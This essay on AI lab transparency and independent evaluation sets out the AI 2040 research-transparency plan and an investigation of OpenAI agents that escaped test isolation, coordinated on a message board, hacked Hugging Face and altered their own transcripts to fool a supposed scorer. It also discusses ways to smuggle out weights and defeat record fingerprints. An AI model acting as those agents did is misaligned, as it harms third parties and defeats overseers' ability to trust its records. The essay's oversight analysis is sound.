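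Cotra wants investigators to practise evidence transparency, which means publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence showed. She expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set safety standards. People could also judge the investigators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

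The first of these benefits has little to do with catching a dishonest lab, and for it the quantity of disclosure, or at least the detail, matters in its own right. Heron's lab might describe its monitoring system truthfully and consistently in two paragraphs, but that description would be no use to another lab that wanted to build one.

Apollo Research takes a different approach from Cotra's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. This need not conflict with Cotra's argument if the claims are precise enough. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four that a lab should be able to make about whether its models try to subvert their developers:

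1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The lab would detect it in the model's reasoning.

How much an outsider needs to see depends on the claim. Two of Apollo's claims appear below with three others that Heron's lab might make.

| What the lab claims | What would disprove it | What an outsider would need |
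|---|---|---|
| Heron asks before deleting files 98% of the time | A clearly different rate in ordinary use | About 1,000 cases that the outsider picks at random |
| A person reviews every alert about Heron | One alert that nobody reviewed | Every alert and review from weeks that the outsider picks |
| The lab has published all its safety tests | One unpublished test | A dated list of tests, made before the results came in |
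| Heron never attempted subversion during internal use | One attempt | Every internal transcript, or a reliable way to search them all |
| Training did not encourage subversion | A training task that rewarded it | The training tasks, the scoring rules and the code |

A modest sample is enough to check the claim about deleting files. With 1,000 random cases, the margin of error around 98% is about one percentage point. To check the claim that the lab has published all its tests, the outsider needs a complete list of them but not their contents. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

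An outsider would need far more to check the word "never." Suppose Heron's lab has 10 million internal transcripts, and Heron attempted subversion in 100 of them. An outsider who read 1,300 at random, about as many as METR's investigators received from OpenAI, would have roughly a 1.3% chance of finding at least one attempt. To have a 95% chance, the outsider would need to read about 300,000. Nobody could read that many, so the outsider would have to use an AI model to search them, and then show that the model doesn't miss attempts.

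This does not require the public to see the same records as the outsider. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore started giving a METR team employee-like access and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This is a reasonable compromise if evaluators can publish enough evidence for readers to judge their conclusions. If they can publish only the conclusions, the public has to trust their judgement as well as their honesty. Even METR's detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, which Cotra offers as a good example, did not include the prompts or code METR used in its analysis.

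Apollo's claim about training is probably the hardest for an outsider to check. Transcripts could show that Heron attempted subversion, but not whether the lab had accidentally rewarded it for doing so. An outsider would need Heron's training records to find that out, and those are the records that competitors would most like to see.

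## What would publishing the full research record require?

The most detailed proposal for opening training records to everyone is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by six researchers. In it, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the world delays building it until 2040. The group calls this policy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, describing it in the launch post as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

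Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, listed the plan's principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, with buying time first and total research transparency second. The two are connected because governments that want to slow AI down have to agree on which research to ban, and they can't ban a method they have never heard of. The plan would let governments see one another's research and open it to the public. Roughly speaking, outsiders could also run any experiment that a researcher can.

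### Two kinds of data centre and three stores

Publishing almost everything about a model while keeping the model itself secret is hard, because researchers need the same computers for both. The plan therefore separates large AI data centres into two kinds. Inference centres would run finished models for customers. They would accept any request, but run only approved models and release only text that monitors had verified as the model's real output. Research centres would train new models and run experiments, and the public would see their work. They are more dangerous than inference centres because someone could use them to make AI improve itself very quickly.

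Companies would still own and operate the research centres, and several would share each campus. American and Chinese auditors would use their own monitoring devices to make sure that every company recorded its activity in two internal stores. A third store would be public.

| Store | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed internal store | Weights, the model's internal calculations, some training data and some training settings | Nobody, including the lab's own staff |
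| Readable internal store | Everything else, including code, prompts and AI agents' chains of thought | People working inside the centre; anyone else on request |
| Public store | Everything that enters or leaves the centre, including researchers' activity and the public's requests | Everyone |

Suppose a university researcher suspects that Heron 2's lab accidentally rewarded it for deceiving people. She could ask for the code that scored its answers, or have an AI search the readable store for training tasks that rewarded deception. She could also buy computing time inside the centre, take a half-trained version of Heron 2, and continue its training without the suspicious tasks. If the new version did not deceive people, she would have good evidence that those tasks caused the deception. She would never have a copy of the weights, and the public store would show her requests and results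 to everyone, including the lab. Today, hardly anyone outside a lab can study its models this way.

All of this depends on companies keeping their internal stores complete. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines how two countries that distrust each other might check for omissions. Devices on the network cables would capture the traffic. Each data centre would have to commit to its records in advance, for instance by handing over a short digital fingerprint of each one, which would no longer match if someone altered the record. Inspectors would then pick records at random and examine them on computers with no outside connection.

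If one record in 1,000 were false, a random check of 5,000 records would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one false record. Sampling should therefore catch a large hidden training run, which would require many false records, but it would probably miss a handful of doctored records.

### What would stay private

Even this plan would not publish the full research record. Nobody outside the lab could download Heron 2's weights. Some of the training data would also stay in the closed store, so a novelist might still be unable to check whether the lab had trained the model on her books.

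Ordinary users' conversations would also stay out of public view. Models that do AI research would run inside the research centres, under the closest supervision. Inference centres would have to log other dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Zero data retention could cover most everyday use of models behind the frontier, including legal and medical work. Guards would physically carry all the high-risk logs, and some of the ordinary logs companies had kept, to the research centres for safety researchers to study.

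*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that these privacy protections are weak. The plan caps full zero data retention for consumers at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a common AI chip, while the cap for computing without it is 100 billion. Monitors would have physical access to nearly all AI use, and little would stop a government from dropping the privacy rules later. One of the plan's creators replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing had zero data retention. That would help with the caps, but it doesn't address the risk that a government drops the rules.

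### What fits through one megabyte per second

Almost anything in the readable store could become public, but only gradually, because the plan limits outgoing data to about 1 megabyte per second, mainly to stop anyone from smuggling out the weights. People would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction, and whatever they took out would also go into the public store.

At one megabyte per second, a channel carries 86.4 gigabytes a day. The table shows how long various items would take to send out if each used the whole channel. It assumes that a long agent transcript has a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At about four characters per token, that is 4 megabytes of plain text.

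| What leaves | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One long agent transcript | 4 megabytes | 4 seconds |
| A million lines of training code | About 40 megabytes | 40 seconds |
| 1,300 long transcripts, the number METR's investigators received from OpenAI | 5.2 gigabytes | 87 minutes |
| A set of weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
| 10 million long transcripts | 40 terabytes | 463 days |

The limit makes stealing weights slow. A thief who could hide the weights in only 1% of the traffic would need more than three years to get a terabyte out, and by then the model would be badly out of date. The limit does almost nothing to protect algorithms, and it isn't meant to.

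But 11.6 days is not very long, and a thief could shorten it. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the time to 2.9 days, though it would somewhat reduce the model's quality. If ten campuses held the same weights and each had its own 1-megabyte limit, ten thieves could take a tenth each and finish the uncompressed version in a little over a day. The limit therefore only gives other defences time to work. Monitors would have to notice who was buying so much capacity and refuse to release files that nobody could read. They would also have to look for weights hidden inside files that seem innocent, which is much harder.

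The same limit also could not apply everywhere. Weights have to travel from the research centres to the inference centres, and they are far too large for such a slow channel. The inference centres also have to answer customers. If a million people were chatting at once and each received 200 characters a second, the replies alone would take 200 megabytes per second. The plan has to rely on checking that each reply came from the model at these centres instead. A thief might find it easier to attack an inference centre than the limited channel.

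The channel could carry about 21,600 long agent transcripts a day, which is more than any team of people could read but far fewer than a large research centre might produce. If a centre ran 100,000 agents at once, each writing 200 characters a second, they would produce 20 megabytes per second, twenty times the channel's limit. Compressing the text to a quarter of its size would still leave five times the limit, so at most a fifth of the transcripts could be sent out, and only if the channel carried nothing else.

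Outsiders would therefore have to rely heavily on AI models that searched the readable store and sent out short reports. This departs from full-record disclosure, since the public would again be reading summaries. It is still much better than what labs offer now, because outsiders would choose the questions and could ask for the underlying text. They would need to choose the model carefully, since Heron 2 would be a poor choice for searching its own transcripts if it had deceived its developers.

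The auction could also let a lab outbid a small research group or buy up capacity to delay an embarrassing request. The lab couldn't do so secretly, but the delay might still serve its purpose. Because buyers would pay for data that everyone else then got free, each might wait for someone else to bid. Reserving part of the channel for universities and safety researchers would reduce both problems.

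### Four options for a treaty

The AI Futures team compared total research transparency with three alternatives. It wanted any deal to let the US and China verify compliance without trusting each other, protect model weights from the best government hackers, and let the public keep using frontier models.

| | Where research happens | What leaves | Can outsiders judge safety arguments? | Estimated share of algorithms leaked |
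|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | In monitored centres that outsiders can also use | Nearly everything except weights and some data | Yes, in detail | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Behind a security boundary that staff can cross | Weights, to inference centres; reports that both governments approve; the staff themselves | Depends on the redactions | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | In sealed centres where staff and auditors have to stay | Weights only, to inference centres | No | 14% |
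| Shut it all down | Nowhere; the treaty bans large-scale AI research | Nothing new | There are no new models to judge | No new algorithms |

Under filtered transparency, auditors would write reports on the models' abilities and designs, and the two governments could redact those reports heavily or hardly at all. Guards could search people's bags as they left, but the team still expects nearly half of the algorithms to leak, mainly because people would remember them.

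Algorithmic security would deal with this by requiring researchers and auditors to live on site and not communicate with anyone outside. Even an ordinary written report would be risky, since somebody could encode part of the weights in its wording. The rest of the world would have to trust a few auditors who weren't allowed to explain their conclusions. Probably few good researchers would accept these conditions for years.

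The fourth option, part of a stricter policy that the team calls Plan S, would ban large-scale research, so it needs no research transparency. Governments would enforce the ban by requiring owners of computing power to declare it and by inspecting buildings.

The choice among the first three depends mostly on whether secret AI projects or bad regulation is the greater danger. Publishing more helps a secret project, but it also helps the public and governments understand what they are regulating. The team considers bad regulation the greater danger and so prefers total research transparency.

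### How reliable are the leak estimates?

The team calls the three percentages very rough best guesses and notes that its members aren't security experts. The figures depend mainly on how much future progress will come from ideas that people can easily pass on, such as a better model design, and how much from things they can't, such as enormous datasets. The team would like experts to make their own forecasts, including how quickly the algorithms would leak, which matters because methods lose value with age. Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the day after the launch, that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about AI's future and the best strategies.

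Researchers don't agree on where past progress came from. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made the first stage of training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2026), tried to reproduce this gain by removing important innovations one at a time from small training runs. The innovations they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10. They estimated that other published innovations added less than another factor of 10, for a total of under 100. Much of the remaining gain appeared only in larger training runs.

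If that pattern continues, a secret project with few chips would gain less from leaked algorithms than one would expect from the 67% figure. But an average share is a poor guide to the worst case. One exceptional idea that worked on modest hardware could matter more than everything else on the list, and total research transparency would make it public almost at once.

The meaning of "a share of progress" is also unclear. Suppose new algorithms make training 100 times as efficient during the treaty. If the percentages apply to the number of doublings, a secret project would become about 22 times as efficient under total transparency, 9 times under filtered transparency and twice under algorithmic security. If they apply to the size of the gain, the figures would be about 67, 47 and 14.

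The order of the three options seems more reliable than the numbers. Opening everything surely leaks more than redacting it, and redacting leaks more than confining the staff. The most useful result is probably the modest gap between the first two. If nearly half the algorithms would leak from a guarded building anyway, publishing them all gives up less than it appears to.

### The case for opening everything

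The team mainly argues that publishing the full record would help governments make better decisions. To regulate a frontier model, officials have to judge its safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough to use. Almost all the experts who have seen the latest evidence work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Letting rival companies inspect one another would help, since they would be eager to find each other's mistakes, but they would still share an interest in light regulation. Publishing the evidence would let academics, judges and other governments look for mistakes as well.

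Publishing the full record would also make cheating harder. A company planning an illegal training run could study how a few overworked auditors operate and try to get around them, but it couldn't predict what thousands of strangers might look for in the same logs. A lab or a government would also find it harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to it. The training steps that made Heron favour its owner would be recorded in logs that anyone could read.

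Another claimed benefit is that labs would have less reason to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text, because people can monitor it. Each lab still has a reason to explore forms of reasoning that people can't read, in case they work better and a rival develops them first. If all research were public, a lab could see that no rival was seriously pursuing them, and any lab that did would have to share the results.

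This argument is plausible but somewhat overstated. The first lab to use a new method would still have a head start, and labs would also compete on data, chips and customers. Open research has also often made AI advance faster. Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The plan deals with this by having governments ban dangerous methods and steer companies towards progress that comes from using more computing power. The slowdown would therefore come from the treaty, and publishing everything without one might speed AI up.

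Ajeya Cotra wrote her response, *Total research transparency would be nice*, just after running METR's 2026 study of internal risks at four companies. METR had to show that each question it asked was clearly connected to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask for basic information such as a detailed description of the training process. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

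The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could see everything. When Cotra and her colleagues could talk to more people, they heard many considerations they had missed. She argues that if the research were public, scientists wouldn't have to know in advance which facts would matter.

Cotra also thinks compliance would become almost trivial to check. Many companies say they don't want to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, since that might teach models to hide bad reasoning. Several have reported doing it by accident. "Too much" is vague enough to invite long legal disputes, but under total research transparency, outsiders, including researchers at rival labs, could inspect the training and object while it was happening.

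The AI Futures team concedes that openness might discourage some safety research. If Heron's lab had to publish every test of Heron's misbehaviour, it might run fewer, or choose ones Heron would pass. Any disclosure rule carries this risk, but it seems less serious here because outsiders could buy computing time and run the embarrassing tests themselves.

### What it would cost, and who would have to agree

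The most obvious drawback is that labs would lose their trade secrets. Companies would keep their weights, so they could still sell access to their models, but rivals could copy a training method as soon as a lab published it. Investors might then pay for fewer experiments. People who want AI to advance more slowly may not mind, but some of the lost research would have been useful and harmless. The team expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the idea.

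The next problem is secret projects, which according to the plan would be slow even with good algorithms because they would have so few chips. In one version of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million. This argument is reasonable as long as computing power remains essential. It would fail if somebody published a method that made a small data centre enough, so the plan also tries to discourage the search for new algorithms.

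Published research, like published weights, can't be taken back. If the treaty collapsed after five years, the US would have lost most of its lead in algorithms, and dozens of companies around the world might be able to build superintelligence where only a few could before. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies to catch up because it fears that one company or government with the best AI could dominate everyone else. Someone who worries more about careless developers than about powerful ones could reasonably reject the plan because it would let so many companies catch up.

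The treaty may be the hardest part. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports more public knowledge of how labs train AI, but criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on a model that keeps learning while people use it, and everyone hears about it quickly because the research is open. Chinese regulators think it is fine, while American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and China finally agrees to a ban if the US accepts one too. The plan would also leave each country able to destroy the other's AI data centres, so a failed negotiation could do extreme damage.

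The critique also doubts that China would want such an invasive deal. China might not expect to fall far behind, or might not believe a gap of several months could be decisive. One of the plan's creators replied that if China did catch up, the US would have more reason to sign. On the missing procedure, he thought open research with improvised negotiations would still be better than the present situation. That may be true once a treaty exists, but it doesn't give either government much reason to sign one.

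A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post suggested that if voters and Congress became frightened enough of AI to support a treaty with China, the US government might take over the AI companies. The plan assumes private companies will keep running the research centres. A government that owned them might be even less willing to publish their work, particularly if it had military uses for the research.

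No lab could carry out the plan alone. If Heron's lab published its code and experiments, its rivals could use them without publishing anything themselves, and no auditors would confirm that the record was complete. The lab could more realistically publish its methods after a year or two, or open its internal records to a few outsiders bound by confidentiality. Either option would lose much of the proposal's appeal, because regulators need current evidence and a small group wouldn't ask as wide a range of questions as the public would.

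Cotra calls total research transparency "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and the US would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, and especially favors placing them inside the companies. She thinks this system could achieve a great deal, though anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether people can trust the most powerful AI systems. The evidence transparency Cotra proposed in September would be a smaller step and wouldn't need a treaty with China.

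## What happened when outsiders read a lab's agent transcripts?

Cotra expects outside auditors to work inside labs, an arrangement that has already been tried once, with difficulty. In the summer of 2026, she and two other investigators read agent transcripts at OpenAI to find out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They saw far more of a lab's records than outsiders usually do, and they explained in unusual detail the limitations of those records and of their own reading.

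### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The test's makers estimate that the task is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

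From July 8, the agents got around those controls. About 1,200 of them left one another messages on an internal OpenAI system, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, breaking into parts of its production systems between July 11 and July 13. METR attributed about 95% of the attacking agents to an unreleased research model and the rest to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. Its logs had contained the explanation the whole time, and in them one agent had written, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

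OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, they traced an alert on June 27 to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal system as a message board, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A lab can evidently have a nearly complete record of its agents' actions without knowing what is in it.

Outsiders who read the transcripts found a different main motive for the attack than the one commonly assumed. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the agents' goal as stealing the test's solutions, the common view at the time. The transcripts showed that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of finding one another. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging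 Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check. A lab that believed the first explanation might have responded by hiding the answers better, which would not have addressed the agents' main motive.

The agents' reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. The investigators searched for agents that had thought about warning a human. They found between three and six examples, but none of those agents actually warned a human.

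### Three visits to OpenAI

METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because their data kept turning out to be incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts they could read | How complete the set was |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | They couldn't tell |
| August 5–6 | The same set of about 285 | About 30% of the agents' relevant activity |
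| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in all | Just over 90% of activity on the message board |

Every transcript included the agent's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also gave the investigators a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries combined into more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators interviewed nine of the company's researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the unreleased model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

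The investigators used the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete. On the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and found the agent for 25% of them. Because the search missed some matches, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. After OpenAI supplied more transcripts, the investigators tried again with 100 random messages and found the exact action that had produced each of 93 messages.

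OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's website. This search missed most of the activity, though it was a sensible way to find relevant material quickly and nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. The larger set came from a simpler search for every agent that had used the message board.

Without the message board, the investigators would have had trouble discovering how much they were missing, and might have published a confident account based on less than a third of the evidence. Outsiders who read a lab's transcripts therefore also need a second record of the same events, preferably one that the lab didn't filter in the same way.

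Even the final set had gaps. Some transcripts broke off early, and others lost short stretches when an agent's computing environment restarted. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from clues, such as moments when an agent checked the date. When they tested the method on actions with known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours, which could put events in the wrong order.

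### When AI does the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was two million, the whole set contained roughly 2 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish it.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the model credits for free, and METR estimated that they were worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much for the investigators to check properly. The agents searched the full set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, and the investigators had no time to go through much of the final analysis for three of those behaviours.

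Some of the AI readers' mistakes were simple. One reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice each mistake.

More worryingly, the AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a bland, false description. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious it was, since the other agents on the message board had approved.

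The AI readers also ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. OpenAI could have used an open-weight model from another developer as a second reader, running it on OpenAI's own computers so that no raw reasoning left the company. A second reader wouldn't have prevented ordinary mistakes, but two unrelated models are less likely to excuse the same behaviour.

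METR thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Both claims seem true, and together they complicate the case for full-record disclosure. If a lab published all its transcripts, few universities could afford to have them read on this scale, though they could still answer narrower questions. At the same average cost, having AI read 50 random transcripts would come to about $15,000, and people could check a fair amount of the result by hand.

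### Transcripts that the agents had altered

On the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should have returned the word "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably higher, because the AI readers missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

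The alterations the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments. Judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer and weren't thinking about human readers. Many also wanted to erase earlier evidence of cheating. The investigators found no case in which this worked before July 13, the end of the study period, but they couldn't rule it out because a successful attempt might leave no trace.

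An earlier search for deception had missed the alterations. The agents' raw reasoning made the alterations much easier to confirm, because agents often remarked that a trick had worked. The agent that produced "SPOOFTEST", for example, noted with excitement that the real output hadn't appeared. The investigators would have been much less likely to work out what had happened if OpenAI had given them only the recorded actions and results, or its own summaries. This is one of the best arguments for showing evaluators the raw chain of thought.

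That advantage may not last. The agents seemed not to expect the scorer to read their reasoning, and METR isn't sure why. This may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that nobody grades their reasoning. Models that expected someone to read it might be more careful about what they wrote.

Altered transcripts are also a problem for proposals to verify a lab's records with digital fingerprints, which reveal only changes made after the fingerprint is taken. If an agent causes the system to record a false result, the fingerprint will match the false version.

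Investigators therefore need records from systems that the agents didn't control. Hugging Face had some, and The Decoder reports that the company's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The message board was a less certain check, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR thought the agents probably hadn't changed the board much, since it had seen them try to edit or delete messages but never succeed.

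### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI agreed to an investigation of seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. The test had contributed, because impossible tasks led the agents to look for ways to cheat.

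The agreement left out some of the most important questions:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were adequate

The investigation also covered a narrow range of dates. Its official period was June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and they continued to attack OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

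As a result, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for an account of OpenAI's conduct. The company is fairly frank in its technical report, where it describes the alerts that staff saw and admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But METR and Redwood didn't see the report before publication, and their agreement didn't cover checking it. Forlini points out that the report left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, as well as messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's account of the same attack included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

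OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except the general scope and terms of their work. For intellectual property reasons, it removed details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model, figures on transcript length, and parts of some agents' names.

OpenAI gave the same reason for limiting the investigators to thirty of the more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning in their private report. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, but decided against paraphrasing at least one because they weren't sure what the agent had meant, which is when readers most need the original words. The limit is hard to justify as a protection against distillation, since a hundred short excerpts would be nearly worthless for that purpose, but particular passages might still have revealed something about OpenAI's training methods.

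The investigators did get one useful concession, a statement at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Readers can't see what is missing, but they know the investigators considered anything removed without a note unimportant to those conclusions.

The complete transcripts contained stolen credentials and working attacks on Hugging Face, so publishing them in August could have harmed the company again. That was a better reason to withhold them than intellectual property, but it weakens as companies cancel credentials and repair flaws. OpenAI could eventually publish the message board without the dangerous material, which would let other researchers check much of the investigators' account while keeping the raw reasoning private. Someone would first have to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, and would probably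 need AI to read them.

### Was it an excellent precedent?

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. When the investigators found gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data, including evidence that made its first selection look poor.

A month earlier, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's summary of that proposal is a fair standard for judging this one.

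| What METR said investigators would need | What they got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the scope |

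METR had also said that a full investigation might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. By that standard, the work at OpenAI was a good preliminary investigation.

Critics were much harsher, saying that three people and six days were far too few and that OpenAI should not have chosen the questions. Some refused to call the report independent because OpenAI could edit it and could choose not to invite the investigators back. They wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that government investigators get after a plane crash. One critic argued that when METR learned the agents had begun cooperating before the period it was studying, it should have asked OpenAI to extend the dates and withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

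METR's own account supports part of the complaint about independence. METR took no payment apart from the free credits, but it depends on good relations with the companies it examines. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but wrote that the risk of discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction.

The case for withdrawing seems weaker, because without METR and Redwood the public would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI's report and would probably have known much less about the agents' reasoning and the altered transcripts. But calling the precedent "excellent" is too generous, since it affects what later investigators can expect and it gave the company the right to choose the questions and cut the answers. The arrangement would be a good model for the first two weeks after an incident, if someone with broader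 powers then took over.

### The questionnaire method

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a questionnaire. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents escaped from test environments in some incidents, and made up results or tried to hide what they had done in others.

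Because four companies took part, METR could show that such behaviour wasn't peculiar to one lab. The OpenAI investigation had no permission to consider that question. But METR had to take more on trust. In a footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra notes that all four companies said they didn't use model designs that reason in a form people can't read. This may well be true, but METR had no way to check it that was comparable to tracing 100 random messages.

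The companies could redact their answers as they saw fit, and redaction took months. At OpenAI, by contrast, the investigators submitted their last major draft on August 19 and published a week later. The public already knew about the attack, which probably gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. A company answering a questionnaire about risks in general is under less pressure.

A third method is to let outsiders read what a lab has cut from its own report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is an easy way to find out whether a lab's redactions hide anything important. It is much less useful for finding problems the lab itself has overlooked, which turned out to matter a great deal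 at OpenAI.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to accept embedded evaluators and promised them freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, soon set out conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

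In the negotiations, both companies offered less than they had promised. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether lab employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar evaluators from working inside two labs at once.

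Until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that the evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

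The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who spends months inside a lab will remember things that redaction can't remove, and could move to a competitor. A ban on working inside two labs at once would reduce that risk, but it would also make it harder for the same people to compare labs, which was the main strength of the *Frontier Risk Report*.

Letting a lab approve whole reports is harder to defend. A lab can protect a secret by cutting the sentence that contains it, and doesn't need a veto over the conclusions. Anthropic's explanation, that new firms need time to learn, is a good reason to correct their mistakes before publication, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should have the final say if it and a firm disagree.

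Even narrow redactions can do damage, because trade secrets and evidence about risk are often the same information. One person with experience of the labs told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, details of how OpenAI trained its unreleased model are valuable to competitors, but people would also need them to understand why the agents behaved as they did. An evaluator with the editorial independence to publish every conclusion can still be unable to publish the evidence for it.

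On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays Accenture, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

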